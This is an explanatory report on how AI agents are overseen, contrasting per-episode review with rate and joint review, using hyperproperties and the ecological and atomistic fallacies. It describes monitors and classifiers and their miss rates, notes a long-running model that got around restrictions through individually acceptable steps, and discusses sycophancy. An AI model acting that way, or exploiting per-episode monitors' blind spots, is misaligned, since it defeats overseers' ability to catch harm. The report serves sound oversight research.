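# Judging AI Agents by Single Episodes or by Aggregate Behavior

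## What an episode is and how AI agents are reviewed

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps, using tools that act on the world. For example, a restaurant's agent might read a complaint, look up the order and send a refund, whereas a chatbot would only explain the refund policy. Companies use agents to answer complaints, write software and maintain web pages, and someone has to decide whether an agent behaves acceptably. That overseer can pass or fail each run separately, and can also assess the combined effect of many runs on one person, a population or everyone the agent serves.

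*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh) describes an agent as a language model joined to an "action layer". The model interprets a goal and plans how to reach it, and the action layer carries out the plan through tools, memory and outside services. Because the agent chooses the procedure, a person who delegates a goal also delegates some judgment. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that the share of tools that let agents edit files, run code or move money rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

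### One refund

Suppose a food-delivery company runs an agent that is allowed to grant refunds, and a user writes that a dish was missing from last night's order. The agent's task consists of this request and the company's refund rules. The agent works in steps, each made up of one action and the response to it. In a step, the agent either sends the user a message and gets a reply, or makes a tool call, which is a structured request to another program, and gets a result. Here the agent asks for the order number, calls one tool to verify the user's identity and another to read the order, finds that the rules allow a refund for a missing dish, calls a third tool to refund $12, confirms the refund to the user, and stops. An episode is everything that happens from the arrival of the task until the agent stops.

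Real tests are similar. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives an example in which a support agent must verify identity, process a refund of at most 100 and send a confirmation, all within ten turns. Other episodes run longer. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated bank, tasks require 1 to 33 tool calls, with an average of 9.5.

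Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, study a live agent that handles complaints for Keeta, a food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan. They give the episode an exact form, which for n steps is

τ = (x₀, o₁, a₁, y₁, …, oₙ, aₙ, yₙ, z)

Here x₀ is the state of the business at the start, such as whether the courier has delivered the order. At step t the agent sees oₜ, takes the action aₜ and gets the result yₜ. The last term, z, is the outcome for the business, such as a refund or a transfer to a human.

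An episode's transcript, also called a trace, records the messages, the tool calls and their results, and often the model's written reasoning. The agent's final message may not match what happened. Anthropic's guide describes an agent that says it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation, and a refund agent could promise money that it never sent. Careful reviewers therefore check the order and payment records as well as the transcript.

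### From one user to the whole deployment

The same user may return next week about a late delivery, and again in the spring. A person's history of use is the ordered sequence of all their episodes with an AI system. The agent may remember none of this history unless its developer has given it a memory that lasts across episodes.

In this report, the customer is the organization that configures an agent and offers it to users. Here that is the delivery company, and the diner is the user. The configuration determines what counts as correct. Jiang and colleagues write it as c = (s, w, p), where s is the written procedure the agent must follow, w is the set of tools it has and p is its standing instructions. A refund that is right under one procedure can be wrong under another, so they judge each failure against the procedure in force when it happened.

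The widest unit is the deployment, which covers all episodes of one AI system across its users and customers over a stated period. Keeta's agent works in seven regions. It first ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Keeta is one of many customers using that model. The period has to be stated because systems change while keeping the same name. Jiang and colleagues built six versions of the in-house model that was to replace GPT-5.4, while the company's procedures changed on a separate schedule.

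Many writers call an episode a "trajectory", but others use that word for something far longer. Anthropic's guide treats it as a synonym for the transcript, and Jiang and colleagues use it for a single conversation. In OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), it means one run, which may last for weeks. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) use it for a person's dealings with an assistant over time, which "may span several sessions" and include changes in the person. *Position* (2026), a paper on language models and well-being, also uses the word in this longer sense, listing regret and gradual over-reliance among "trajectory-level harms". A "trajectory-level" check may therefore be a program that reads one transcript from beginning to end, or a study that follows people for months. From here on, "episode" means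 a single run, however long, and "history of use" means the longer sequence of dealings.

### Three ways to review

Per-episode review passes or fails each episode on its own record. The reviewer may be a few lines of code that check the payment records for the refund, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories such as "allow" and "block"), a judging model that reads the transcript against written criteria, or a person. According to Anthropic's guide, code is fast and cheap but rejects valid solutions that nobody foresaw, while judging models can handle free-form text but must be checked against human experts, who are slow and expensive.

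Keeta's procedure takes several steps to reach a verdict on a single conversation. A screening model first ranks conversations by how suspicious they look. The most suspicious are then analyzed in more depth, along with a sample of borderline cases and a sample of rare or innocent-looking ones. The last sample is included so that new kinds of failure can still be found. An analyst model identifies what the user asked for, what the agent did or promised, and whether that broke a rule. A separate reviewer model challenges the analysis and returns a verdict of bad, expected or inconclusive. The analyst and reviewer are both outside models, so the agent never judges itself, and neither is shown which model produced the conversation or how earlier checks scored it.

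In rate review, a reviewer counts per-episode verdicts or outcomes and judges the rate. Jiang and colleagues divide the number of confirmed bad conversations by the number in the whole set. On a fixed set of test cases, their model's rate fell from 6.42% to 1.97% over five rounds of retraining, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. If the confirmed cases really are bad, these figures are lower bounds, because conversations that were not analyzed in depth or had an inconclusive verdict are included in the total but never counted as failures. In its guide for developers, OpenAI likewise describes grading single traces, then using the grades across many examples to see whether a change has made the agent better or worse.

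A rate can also measure consistency. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of customer-service agents, proposed pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. An agent that succeeds three times in four has a pass^3 of 0.75³, or about 42%. A company whose users expect the same treatment every time may care more about the 42% than the 75%.

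Joint review examines several episodes together, so that evidence in one can change how reviewers read another. Suppose an agent pays a user $150 when its limit is $100. The payment looks like a breach until reviewers see the previous day's transcript, in which a human supervisor promised the user the larger sum. Similarly, a payment that looks correct can turn out to be wrong if another transcript shows that the user was already paid for the same missing dish. Rate review leaves the verdict on each episode unchanged, while joint review can revise it or reach a verdict on the pair that neither transcript would support alone. Nobody can consider a million transcripts at once, so joint reviewers have to select a group, for instance by user or topic, or work from summaries and summaries of those summaries. Aggregate review consists of rate review and joint review.

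### When review happens

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, call intervention before or during operation "control" and use "oversight" only for policy and for review after the fact. This report uses "oversight" in the more common sense, which covers all of these, because it is more convenient.

Review can come before an action takes effect. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users to approve commands one by one. In August 2026, Anthropic made a classifier the default for most subscribers. It checks tool calls before they run and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users had been approving 97% of the requests. The company also inserted one plainly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers. The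 testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. A delivery company could similarly hold every refund above a set amount until a classifier or a clerk reviews it. The reviewer decides on a single step but takes into account the episode so far.

A monitor can review an agent's run while it is still in progress. OpenAI built one after a long-running model got around its restrictions through steps that each looked acceptable on their own. The monitor reads the whole run as it grows, and it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was mistaken. This is still per-episode review, because the monitor reads a single record, however long. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* bases the amount of monitoring an agent needs on the stakes of its actions, whether anyone can undo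 them, and how much freedom the agent's design allows. It counts payments as irreversible, so even a modest refund agent is a candidate for real-time monitoring.

Most transcript review happens after an episode ends, when reviewers have the complete record but can no longer stop the action. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes a system in which a model reads the finished sessions of OpenAI's own coding agents, including their internal reasoning, and passes suspicious ones to people. Joint review also happens mainly at this stage because it requires more than one episode, although a check on a live refund could also consult the user's earlier transcripts.

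Agents are last reviewed during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and training makes highly rewarded behavior more likely. Developers usually give one reward per episode. The scoring rule that Yao and colleagues wrote for their test has the typical form: r = r_action × r_output, where each factor is 0 or 1. r_action is 1 if the database ends in exactly the right state, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the information the user needed. An episode with the right refund but the wrong explanation therefore scores 0. Some training methods use finer signals than one reward per episode. Jiang and colleagues cut a failed conversation at the agent's first wrong decision and train on that decision alone.

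Developers also monitor training for misconduct. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes detectors that run on every token (a word or piece of a word) the model produces and send doubtful cases to investigators that use more computing, with the goal of raising an alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored. Many of these systems work in stages to limit such overhead. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the overhead of one set of classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a heavier analysis only on the small share that the check flags.

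### False alarms and misses

A reviewer can make two kinds of error. A false alarm, or false positive, is an objection to acceptable behavior, such as failing an episode in which the agent refunded a user who was owed the money. A miss, or false negative, is a failure to object to unacceptable behavior, such as passing an episode in which the agent paid an impostor.

Reducing false alarms tends to increase misses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for the classifier as of March 2026. A quick first filter, instructed to err toward blocking, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and let through 6.6% of actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. A slower second stage then reconsidered the actions the filter had flagged, which lowered the false-alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. The false-alarm rates come from 10,000 ordinary tool calls, but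 the miss rates come from only 52 unauthorized actions, so the 17% represents about nine cases and is much less certain than the 0.4%.

Verdicts on whole episodes can also be misses or false alarms. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring rule can miss a violation by passing an agent that returns the right item without first asking the user to confirm, as the shop's policy requires. *Benchmark*, a Princeton University page on the airline tasks in the same test, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks, including incorrect answer keys, which can fail an agent for doing the right thing. Aggregate review can make both kinds of error too. For example, an overseer who concludes from a month of refunds that the agent favors one district has raised a false alarm if the difference was due to chance.

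### The question

A deployment consists of episodes e₁, …, eₙ. Per-episode review applies a rule v to one episode at a time and returns pass or fail. Rate review averages v, or another quantity such as the amount refunded, over the episodes and compares the result with a limit. Joint review applies a rule V to a group of episodes at once, and V need not be built from separate verdicts. All three cost money and produce false alarms and misses, and an overseer has to decide which to rely on to find out whether an agent does harm.

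One approach is to judge single episodes. On this view, harm happens in particular places, an agent that acts acceptably in every episode acts acceptably, and the way to catch missed harms is to have a better reader of transcripts. The opposite approach is to judge aggregates, because overseers ultimately care about what happens to people and populations, and a single transcript matters as data about that. A middle approach is to match the unit to the harm, looking for some harms in single episodes and for others in a history of use or a whole deployment. Li and colleagues come close to this approach when they write of checks on outputs and studies of long use that "Neither can simply stand in for the other." An overseer who takes the middle approach has to decide before any review begins, for each harm, whether one record could show it or whether the requirement at stake applies only to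 sets of episodes.

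## Which harms no single episode can show

Suppose the delivery company requires its refund agent to verify a user's identity before every refund and to refund no more than $100,000 a month. A reviewer can tell from the transcript of one $40 refund whether the agent verified the user, but not whether the month's refunds went over the limit. Computer scientists were studying this difference long before AI agents existed, because many rules about security and quality of service are more like the monthly limit than the identity check.

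### Trace properties and hyperproperties

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) represents one run of a program as a trace, the sequence of states the program passes through. A trace property is the set of traces that some rule allows, and a system satisfies the property if all its traces are in the set. One example in the paper is the rule that a program may not write to the network after reading from a file. Anyone can check this rule one trace at a time. For an agent, a trace property is a requirement, such as the identity check, that each episode meets or fails by itself.

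A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces. Each of those sets is a whole system that the policy allows, so whether a system satisfies a hyperproperty depends on all its traces together. Clarkson and Schneider use response times to show how this differs from a trace property. A one-second limit on the mean response time within each run is a trace property, but the same limit on the mean over all runs is not, because whether a slow run is acceptable then depends on how fast the others were. A system with a few very slow runs can break the per-run limit and still meet the overall one.

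Some hyperproperties require comparing only a few traces. *A temporal logic of security* (Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski, 2013) defines a k-hyperproperty as one that a reviewer can decide by considering at most k traces at a time. Trace properties are the case k = 1. "Never refund the same dish twice" has k = 2, because checking every pair of episodes is enough. Equal treatment of users with the same complaint also concerns pairs. Clarkson and Schneider give an example for any k: a system splits a secret into k shares, and its runs together must never reveal all k. If every refund is $40, the $100,000 monthly budget has k = 2,501, because it takes 2,501 refunds to exceed it. No k works for the overall mean, because an acceptable month can contain any number of slow episodes if it has enough quick ones.

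### The test

Per-episode review applies a rule to each episode and approves a deployment exactly when every episode passes. Deleting episodes from an approved deployment, or pooling two approved deployments, introduces no failing episode, so the reviewer approves the result too. The set of approved deployments is therefore closed under subsets and unions, whatever the rule and however skilled the reviewer.

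The converse is also true. Suppose a policy on whole deployments is closed under subsets and unions. Let v pass an episode if the policy would allow a deployment consisting of that episode alone. If the policy allows a deployment, closure under subsets means it allows each episode alone, so every episode passes v. If every episode passes v, closure under unions means the policy allows them together. Applying v to each episode therefore allows exactly the same deployments as the policy. Lück (2020), in *On the Complexity of Linear Temporal Logic with Team Semantics*, notes this equivalence for sets of traces. Logicians call such requirements "flat". Durand, Kontinen and colleagues (2025), in *The flattening operator in team-based logics*, add that the acceptable sets are then exactly the subsets of one largest acceptable set, which here is P.

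An overseer can determine whether a per-episode rule could match a requirement exactly by asking two questions before reading any transcripts. Could an acceptable deployment become unacceptable if some of its episodes had never happened? Could two acceptable deployments become unacceptable when pooled? Such a rule exists if and only if both answers are no, although it may be hard to write down or apply.

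### Waiting times and refunds

A limit on the mean wait fails the test because removing episodes from a set that meets the limit can leave a set that breaks it. Suppose the company requires a mean of at most 3 minutes, and the agent handles nine episodes in 1 minute each and one in 20. The mean is 2.9 minutes, so the ten episodes together meet the limit, but the slow one alone does not. A reviewer who judges each episode separately must either fail 20-minute episodes, which means rejecting this acceptable set, or pass them, which means also approving a month in which every user waits 20 minutes. Combining sets doesn't cause this problem, since two separate batches that each average at most 3 minutes also average at most 3 together.

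A budget fails the test when batches are pooled. If the agent makes 2,000 refunds of $40 in each half of the month, it spends $80,000 per half, which is under the $100,000 limit, but $160,000 in total. Each refund may be correct, with a real missing dish and a verified user, and a reviewer who passes one has no grounds in the transcripts for failing another. Removing episodes never causes a breach, because it only lowers the total.

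The table applies the test to four requirements.

| Requirement | Survives removing episodes | Survives pooling separate batches | Episodes needed to prove a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify identity before every refund | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Never refund the same dish twice | Yes | No | 2 |
| Refund at most $100,000 a month, at $40 each | Yes | No | 2,501 |
| Keep the month's mean wait to 3 minutes | No | Yes | The whole month |

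The last column also affects when an overseer can act. Once the agent has made refund number 2,501, no later event can bring the month back under budget, so an overseer can raise the alarm at once. A bad mean response time can still recover because, as Clarkson and Schneider observe, adding a run with many quick responses can always bring it down. An overseer who objects to it halfway through the month may therefore turn out to be wrong.

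Means and rates also require counting each episode as often as it occurs. A mathematical set contains each member only once, so nine one-minute waits and one 20-minute wait become the set {1, 20}, whose mean is 10.5 minutes instead of 2.9. Clarkson and Schneider's formula for mean response time has this fault if read literally, because it averages a set of times. One can fix this by labeling each episode with its user and time to make it unique, or by using multisets, which allow repeats, as *Temporal Team Semantics Revisited* (2021) does for traces. For systems that act at random, Clarkson and Schneider attach probabilities to the traces. Deployment logs normally include user and time labels, but a reviewer who deletes duplicate transcripts before calculating a failure rate makes the same mistake.

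Safety rules outside computing commonly set limits as rates. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, note that aviation standards often state acceptable risk as a probability, with fatality rates measured in deaths per 100,000 flight hours. No single flight can meet or break such a standard, though investigators can still learn a great deal from one crash.

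### What a stricter rule costs

When no per-episode rule matches a requirement, an overseer can adopt a stricter rule that guarantees it. Failing every episode longer than 3 minutes keeps the mean duration within its limit. If the company expects at most 4,000 refunds a month, a cap of $25 on each keeps the total within $100,000. But stricter rules also cause false alarms. The time limit rejects the ten acceptable episodes above, and the cap denies full refunds to users who were owed $40.

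In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) prove that for some requirements, a reviewer that judges runs one at a time must either raise false alarms or miss every violation. Their example is a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free, but whose offers must not depend on why the user is busy. In one run, the user is busy with an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same slots are free, but the user is busy with a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Each run is acceptable alone because the assistant offers a free slot. Together they suggest that the reason affected the offer, which makes the pair a witness set, a group of episodes that together establish a violation. Since every run complies when judged alone, a check that never fails a compliant run can never fail any run, whatever model does the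 checking.

Pandey and colleagues also gave such pairs to nine language models. When the models judged the runs one action at a time, they approved almost everything. When they saw both runs together, eight of the nine flagged the violation in all 30 trials, and the ninth did in 17. The models could recognize the problem, but they lacked the evidence when they judged each action separately. The company could also prevent the violation without detecting it, by generating each offer from only the free and busy times, so that the reasons cannot influence the offer.

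A pair of runs is conclusive only if the agent behaves predictably. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant that picks at random among free slots will sometimes offer different ones for no reason. For such an assistant, the requirement becomes that the hidden reason must not affect the probability of any offer. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, shows that if the same offers are possible in both conditions, no finite number of runs can prove a violation with certainty. Detecting a difference of size ε with a fixed error rate takes on the order of 1/ε² runs in each condition, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many. Checking a requirement that seems to need only two episodes may therefore take hundreds if the agent acts at random.

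### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that no single episode shows a harm may mean different things, and the remedies differ.

People who say that no single episode can show a harm may mean that the harm exists only across episodes. Overspending a monthly budget is an example, and reading single transcripts more carefully would not help detect it. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is also a harm of this kind, although it looks as though it belongs to one episode. If a user says that a restaurant was at fault and the agent agrees, the agent may be flattering the user or may be right. Xu defines sycophancy by comparing two runs that differ only in the opinion the user expresses. A sycophantic model changes its verdict to match that opinion. An overseer could instead require every answer to be true, which is a trace property, but this would not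 catch a model that flatters users who happen to be right.

They may mean that the harm lies in one episode but that its record is weak evidence. Suppose the agent refunds a user whose dish did in fact arrive. The mistake belongs entirely to this episode, yet the transcript may look exactly like that of an honest claim. Xu gives a limit on what any reader can do in such cases. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of records from acceptable episodes and P₁ that of records from harmful ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful episodes the reader fails and the share of acceptable ones the reader passes. For every possible reader,

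balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁)

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ give to any one group of records. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Suppose 30% of false claims come with a courier's photograph that shows the dish, no honest claim does, and the records are otherwise alike. Then TV is 0.3, and the best possible balanced accuracy is 65%. A reviewer reaches it by rejecting only the claims with such a photograph, which catches 30% of the false claims and passes all the honest ones. A more skilled reviewer could not do better with the same records, but further evidence could raise the figure, such as information from the restaurant or a history showing that the user reported a missing dish in nine of the last ten orders.

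Xu emphasizes that whether a harm exists only across episodes is a separate question from how much evidence one episode provides. For example, the rule that one customer's data must not affect a system's answers to another is a hyperproperty, because it depends on whether the answer would have been different if the other customer's data had been different. Even so, one answer can be very suspicious. In one of Xu's examples, the system tells a user that their delivery address is "O+", a blood type. If the leaked value were another plausible address, a reader who did not know the right one could do no better than chance at detecting the leak.

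Finally, people may mean that one transcript shows the harm plainly but not its scale or cause. If the agent pays a user without checking identity, any careful reader can see that in the transcript, but can't tell from it whether this happens once a year or in 4% of episodes, or whether the fault lies in the model or in a recent change to a tool. "Never pay an unverified user" is a trace property, while "pay unverified users in fewer than one episode in 1,000" is a hyperproperty, and a company may well want to enforce both. One transcript is enough to prove that the agent broke the first rule, and if the harm is serious, that may be reason enough to stop the agent while someone works out the rate.

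### Steps within an episode

The same logic applies to the steps within an episode. A check that sees only one tool call at a time can enforce only rules that each call meets or breaks on its own. "Verify identity before every refund" can be checked from a single episode but not from a single call, because deleting the verification from a correct episode leaves a refund to an unverified user. The order of steps also matters. Clarkson and Schneider's rule about files and networks allows a program to write and then read, but not to read and then write.

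*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives several reasons why a sequence of tool calls can be harmful even when no single call is. A transfer can be dangerous because of where the agent got the payee's details, and a deletion can be dangerous because nobody approved it. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hospital agent that speeds up several discharges, which are each justified but together violate a rule about the overall observation period. OpenAI's monitor for long-running models addresses the same problem.

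Pandey and colleagues tested this in a calendar task where each disclosure was permissible on its own, but the user had consented to only a limited total. An agent built on a small open model exceeded the total in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the purpose of the task reduced this only to 20 of 60. A guard that tracked what the agent had already disclosed prevented every violation and blocked none of the harmless control runs.

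These cases support reading whole episodes instead of single calls, though they are sometimes cited as evidence that overseers must look beyond single episodes. Pandey and colleagues distinguish eight kinds of authorization failure. A sufficiently well-informed monitor of single runs can cover seven of them, though with some false alarms for one of the seven. Only the kind in the scheduling example requires comparing runs. The proportion depends on how they divided up the failures and doesn't measure how often each kind occurs. Still, it is a reason to try reading the whole transcript before concluding that a harm can't be detected from it.

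### Is a long record just one episode?

One could object that the line between one episode and many is arbitrary. Joining all of a month's transcripts end to end turns the budget into a requirement on a single record. Clarkson and Schneider prove a similar result for requirements where at most k finite traces are always enough to establish a violation that nothing later can repair. Any such requirement is equivalent to a trace property of a larger system, in which each run consists of k runs of the original side by side. In practice, an agent that handled every refund in one month-long run would leave a single transcript that showed the overspending.

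The objection is correct, but it changes the unit of review and so supports the original point. A reviewer who reads 4,000 joined transcripts to find out what they add up to is doing joint review, even if the combined file is called one episode. The same problem can arise with the larger unit. Spending $90,000 a month meets the monthly budget, but over twelve months it exceeds an annual limit of $1 million. How a requirement is classified always depends on where episodes begin and end, so an overseer has to set those boundaries before asking what per-episode review can do.

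A subtler version of the objection is that each episode's record could include the month's running total. A reviewer could then use that record alone to fail any refund that takes the total above $100,000. This is probably the best way to enforce a budget, but the running total comes from all the earlier episodes, so the program that maintains it already aggregates them. The verdict is also easy to misread, because the reviewer fails refund number 2,501, which the agent may have handled exactly as well as the first.

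The running total also shows that checking behavior across episodes doesn't always require rereading them. A million episodes form about 500 billion pairs, too many to compare one by one. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2023) surveys monitors for runs that arrive one after another without limit. Some store the traces of earlier runs and compare each new trace with them, while others convert earlier traces into constraints on later ones. How much a monitor must store depends on the requirement. A budget needs only one number, a mean needs a total and a count, and a ban on double refunds needs a list of the dishes already refunded.

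## The atomistic fallacy and the ecological fallacy

Overseers who have read single episodes usually want to draw conclusions about the deployment, and those who know a customer's incident rate often want to draw conclusions about particular episodes. Either inference can be wrong even when every verdict and count is correct. Social scientists worked on the same problem decades earlier, with voters and states instead of episodes and customers.

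The atomistic fallacy is inferring what holds of groups from what holds of their members, and the ecological fallacy is the reverse, inferring what holds of members from what holds of groups. (Sociologists used "ecological" for studies of areas, such as states or city districts.) Both fallacies draw a conclusion about one level from evidence about the other, with nothing else to connect the two. If someone can supply that connection, the inference is no longer a fallacy.

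Statisticians mostly use the two terms for inferences about relationships between variables. An overseer commits the atomistic fallacy if they find that one customer's longer episodes have more incidents and conclude that customers with longer episodes have more incidents than other customers. The reverse inference is the ecological fallacy.

### Robinson's census figures

*Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, a 1950 paper by the sociologist W. S. Robinson, criticized sociologists for drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for areas, which were often all they had. Robinson used 1930 US census data on illiteracy among people aged ten and over. Across the Census Bureau's nine groups of states, the percentage of Black residents and the percentage of illiterate residents had a correlation of 0.946, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Across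 the 48 states, the correlation was 0.773. Across individuals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was only 0.203. About 16% of Black people were illiterate, compared with 3% of white people, but most illiterate people were white.

For foreign birth, even the sign of the correlation changed. Divisions and states with more immigrants had less illiteracy, with correlations of −0.619 and −0.526 respectively. Yet immigrants themselves were more often illiterate than people born in the country (9.9% against 3.1%), which gives a correlation of +0.118 across individuals. The usual explanation is that immigrants tended to settle where literacy was already high. Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian found in 2011 that Robinson had used the wrong state-level data and corrected −0.526 to −0.46, which is still negative.

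Robinson explained why the correlation across individuals can differ from the correlation across areas. A table for one division has four cells, such as "Black and illiterate", and the individual correlation depends on the counts in those cells. The correlation across areas depends only on the row and column totals, and many different sets of cell counts give the same totals. Correlations across areas also tend to be larger, because averaging removes most of the variation between individuals. Merging states into divisions removes more of it, which is why the correlation rose from 0.773 to 0.946.

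The atomistic fallacy got its name later. Friendly, Monette and Fox (2013), in *Elliptical Insights*, cite Riley (1963) and Alker (1969) for the idea and Diez-Roux (1998) for its place in multilevel analysis. In their example, people with higher incomes might die of heart disease less often within each country, while richer countries have more heart disease because their populations eat more fast food and red meat. A researcher who studied only individuals in one country would then wrongly predict that richer countries have less heart disease.

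Such reversals also occur in recent data. Kuppens and Pollet (2014), in *Mind the level*, reanalyzed a psychological study that had found that people in richer nations felt, on average, less meaning in life. When they added individual income to the analysis, people with higher incomes reported slightly more meaning. The original finding about nations was correct, but the theories used to explain it were about individuals.

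### Two customers

Suppose two customers use the same model, and their overseers sort episodes into short and long ones and count incidents.

| | Short episodes | Long episodes | All episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer A | 36 of 900 (4.0%) | 8 of 100 (8.0%) | 44 of 1,000 (4.4%) |
| Customer B | 1 of 100 (1.0%) | 18 of 900 (2.0%) | 19 of 1,000 (1.9%) |
| Both | 37 of 1,000 (3.7%) | 26 of 1,000 (2.6%) | 63 of 2,000 (3.2%) |

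Long episodes have twice the risk of short ones at each customer. Yet customer B has nine times as many long episodes and fewer than half as many incidents, and long episodes look safer in the pooled data.

Three slopes describe this. The within-group slope is the difference in risk between long and short episodes of the same customer, which is 4 percentage points at A and 1 at B, or 2.5 on average. The between-group slope compares the customers' totals. As the share of long episodes rises from 10% to 90%, the incident rate falls from 4.4% to 1.9%, which amounts to −3.1 points for a change from no long episodes to all long ones. The pooled slope ignores customers and is 2.6 − 3.7 = −1.1 points. The three are connected by a formula:

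pooled slope = w × within-group slope + (1 − w) × between-group slope

Here w is the share of the variation in length that lies within customers. If short episodes count as 0 and long ones as 1, the variance of length is 0.25 overall and 0.09 within each customer, so w is 36% and the pooled slope is 0.36 × 2.5 − 0.64 × 3.125 = −1.1. Friendly and colleagues point out that the pooled slope always lies between the within-customer and between-customer slopes. It therefore mixes two different relationships, in proportions that depend on how the customers use the agent.

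An overseer commits the ecological fallacy by reasoning that long episodes must be safer because customer B has more of them and fewer incidents. If customer A acted on this and made 90% of its episodes long, its incident rate would rise from 4.4% to 7.6%, assuming its rates for each length stayed the same. An overseer commits the atomistic fallacy by reasoning that B must have more incidents than A because long episodes are riskier at every customer and B has more of them. That overseer would send investigators to the wrong customer. Someone who concludes from the pooled row that long episodes are safer commits what Friendly and colleagues call the marginal fallacy. The pooled row describes single episodes but leaves out which customer each one came from.

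The within-group slope isn't necessarily causal, either. An agent may take more steps when a complaint is complicated, and complicated complaints may lead to incidents however many steps the agent takes. In that case, forcing episodes to be short would not halve the risk.

The between-group slope also depends on how the groups are drawn. With only two groups, the correlation between group averages is always exactly 1 or −1 unless the groups tie on either variable, so the two customers would show a perfect relationship between length and incidents whatever the agent did. More groups help only if the overseer chose them without looking at the results. Huang (2026) proves in *A Unified Theory of Scale* that with three or more groups and data that can be divided finely enough, someone who draws the boundaries after seeing the data can produce any correlation from −1 to 1, provided the two variables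 are not exactly linearly related. In a simulation where the correlation at the finest scale was 0.35, Huang sorted the same 400 small areas into 20 connected zones and got correlations from −0.95 to 1.00, depending on how the zones were drawn. An overseer can group episodes by customer, region, week, topic or tool, so it is worth fixing the grouping in advance.

### Errors with similar names

The fallacies of composition and division are older and broader, and neither needs statistics. Composition infers that a whole has a property because its parts do ("every step took under a minute, so the episode did"), and division infers that a part has a property because the whole does ("the deployment is expensive, so this episode is"). Friendly and colleagues treat "fallacy of composition" as another name for the atomistic fallacy, and the two overlap when someone concludes that a deployment is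 safe because its episodes are. But the mistake in the two-customer table is to expect a relationship between two variables to be the same at both levels, which doesn't involve transferring a property from part to whole.

Hasty generalization draws a conclusion about some episodes from too few others. An overseer who reads five transcripts and generalizes to the other 1,995 can correct this error by reading more. Reading all 2,000 would not correct the atomistic fallacy, because the overseer could know the verdict on every episode and still be wrong about the agent's aggregate behavior.

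Simpson's paradox is a pattern in data, not an error of reasoning. It occurs when a relationship that holds in every group reverses once the groups are pooled, as it does in the table. Friendly and colleagues distinguish it from "Robinson's paradox", in which the within-group and between-group slopes have opposite signs. The table contains both, but Robinson's can occur without Simpson's. If the two slopes stayed the same but more than 56% of the variation in length were within customers, the pooled slope would be positive and there would be no reversal.

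### "Every reviewed episode was acceptable, so the deployment is safe"

This argument needs four premises:

1. Reviewers passed every episode they read.
2. Their verdicts were correct.
3. The episodes they did not read are acceptable too.
4. If every episode is acceptable, the deployment is safe.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject a premise. The second premise is false whenever reviewers miss something. The third involves hasty generalization. If reviewers draw 300 episodes at random and find no failures, they can rule out a failure rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. But a 1% rate would still mean about 10,000 failures in a deployment of a million episodes. A sample can therefore support a claim about the failure rate, but not the claim that every episode is acceptable.

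The atomistic fallacy lies in the fourth premise, that episodes that are each acceptable alone are acceptable together. This is true of the identity check and false of the monthly budget. Two questions decide whether a per-episode rule can match a requirement exactly, but only the one about pooling matters here. The premise holds if pooling acceptable sets of episodes always produces an acceptable set. Sets that meet the limit on the mean wait still meet it when pooled, so the premise holds for that limit, even though no per-episode rule matches it exactly.

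The argument is thus sound when the reviewers are accurate, have read every episode, and are checking a requirement that the episodes meet as a group whenever each one meets it. An overseer who has read only a sample can similarly judge whether the failure rate is tolerable. But even accurate reviewers who find every episode correct can't conclude from that alone that the agent stayed within an overall budget or treated users equally.

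### "This group of users has a high rate, so this user is a risk"

The second argument runs in the other direction:

1. Users in this group make false claims at a high rate.
2. This user belongs to the group.
3. The members of the group are alike in this respect.
4. Therefore, this user is likely to make false claims.

People who use the argument rarely state the third premise. Suppose 1,000 users who opened accounts last month have made 10,000 refund claims, of which 500 were false. That is 5%, compared with 1% among older accounts. If all 1,000 users are alike, each lies about once in 20 claims. But if 20 users made all 500 false claims, the other 980 have never lied, and a new user picked at random has a 98% chance of being honest. The group's rate is 5% in both cases, so the company can't tell from the rate which case applies.

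A weaker conclusion doesn't need the third premise. A claim drawn at random from the group has a 5% chance of being false, which is a reasonable starting estimate for a new user's claim if the overseer knows nothing else relevant to it. A history of 40 verified claims would be a reason to lower it. The group's rate may justify checking a claim more closely, but sanctioning the user requires evidence about that user.

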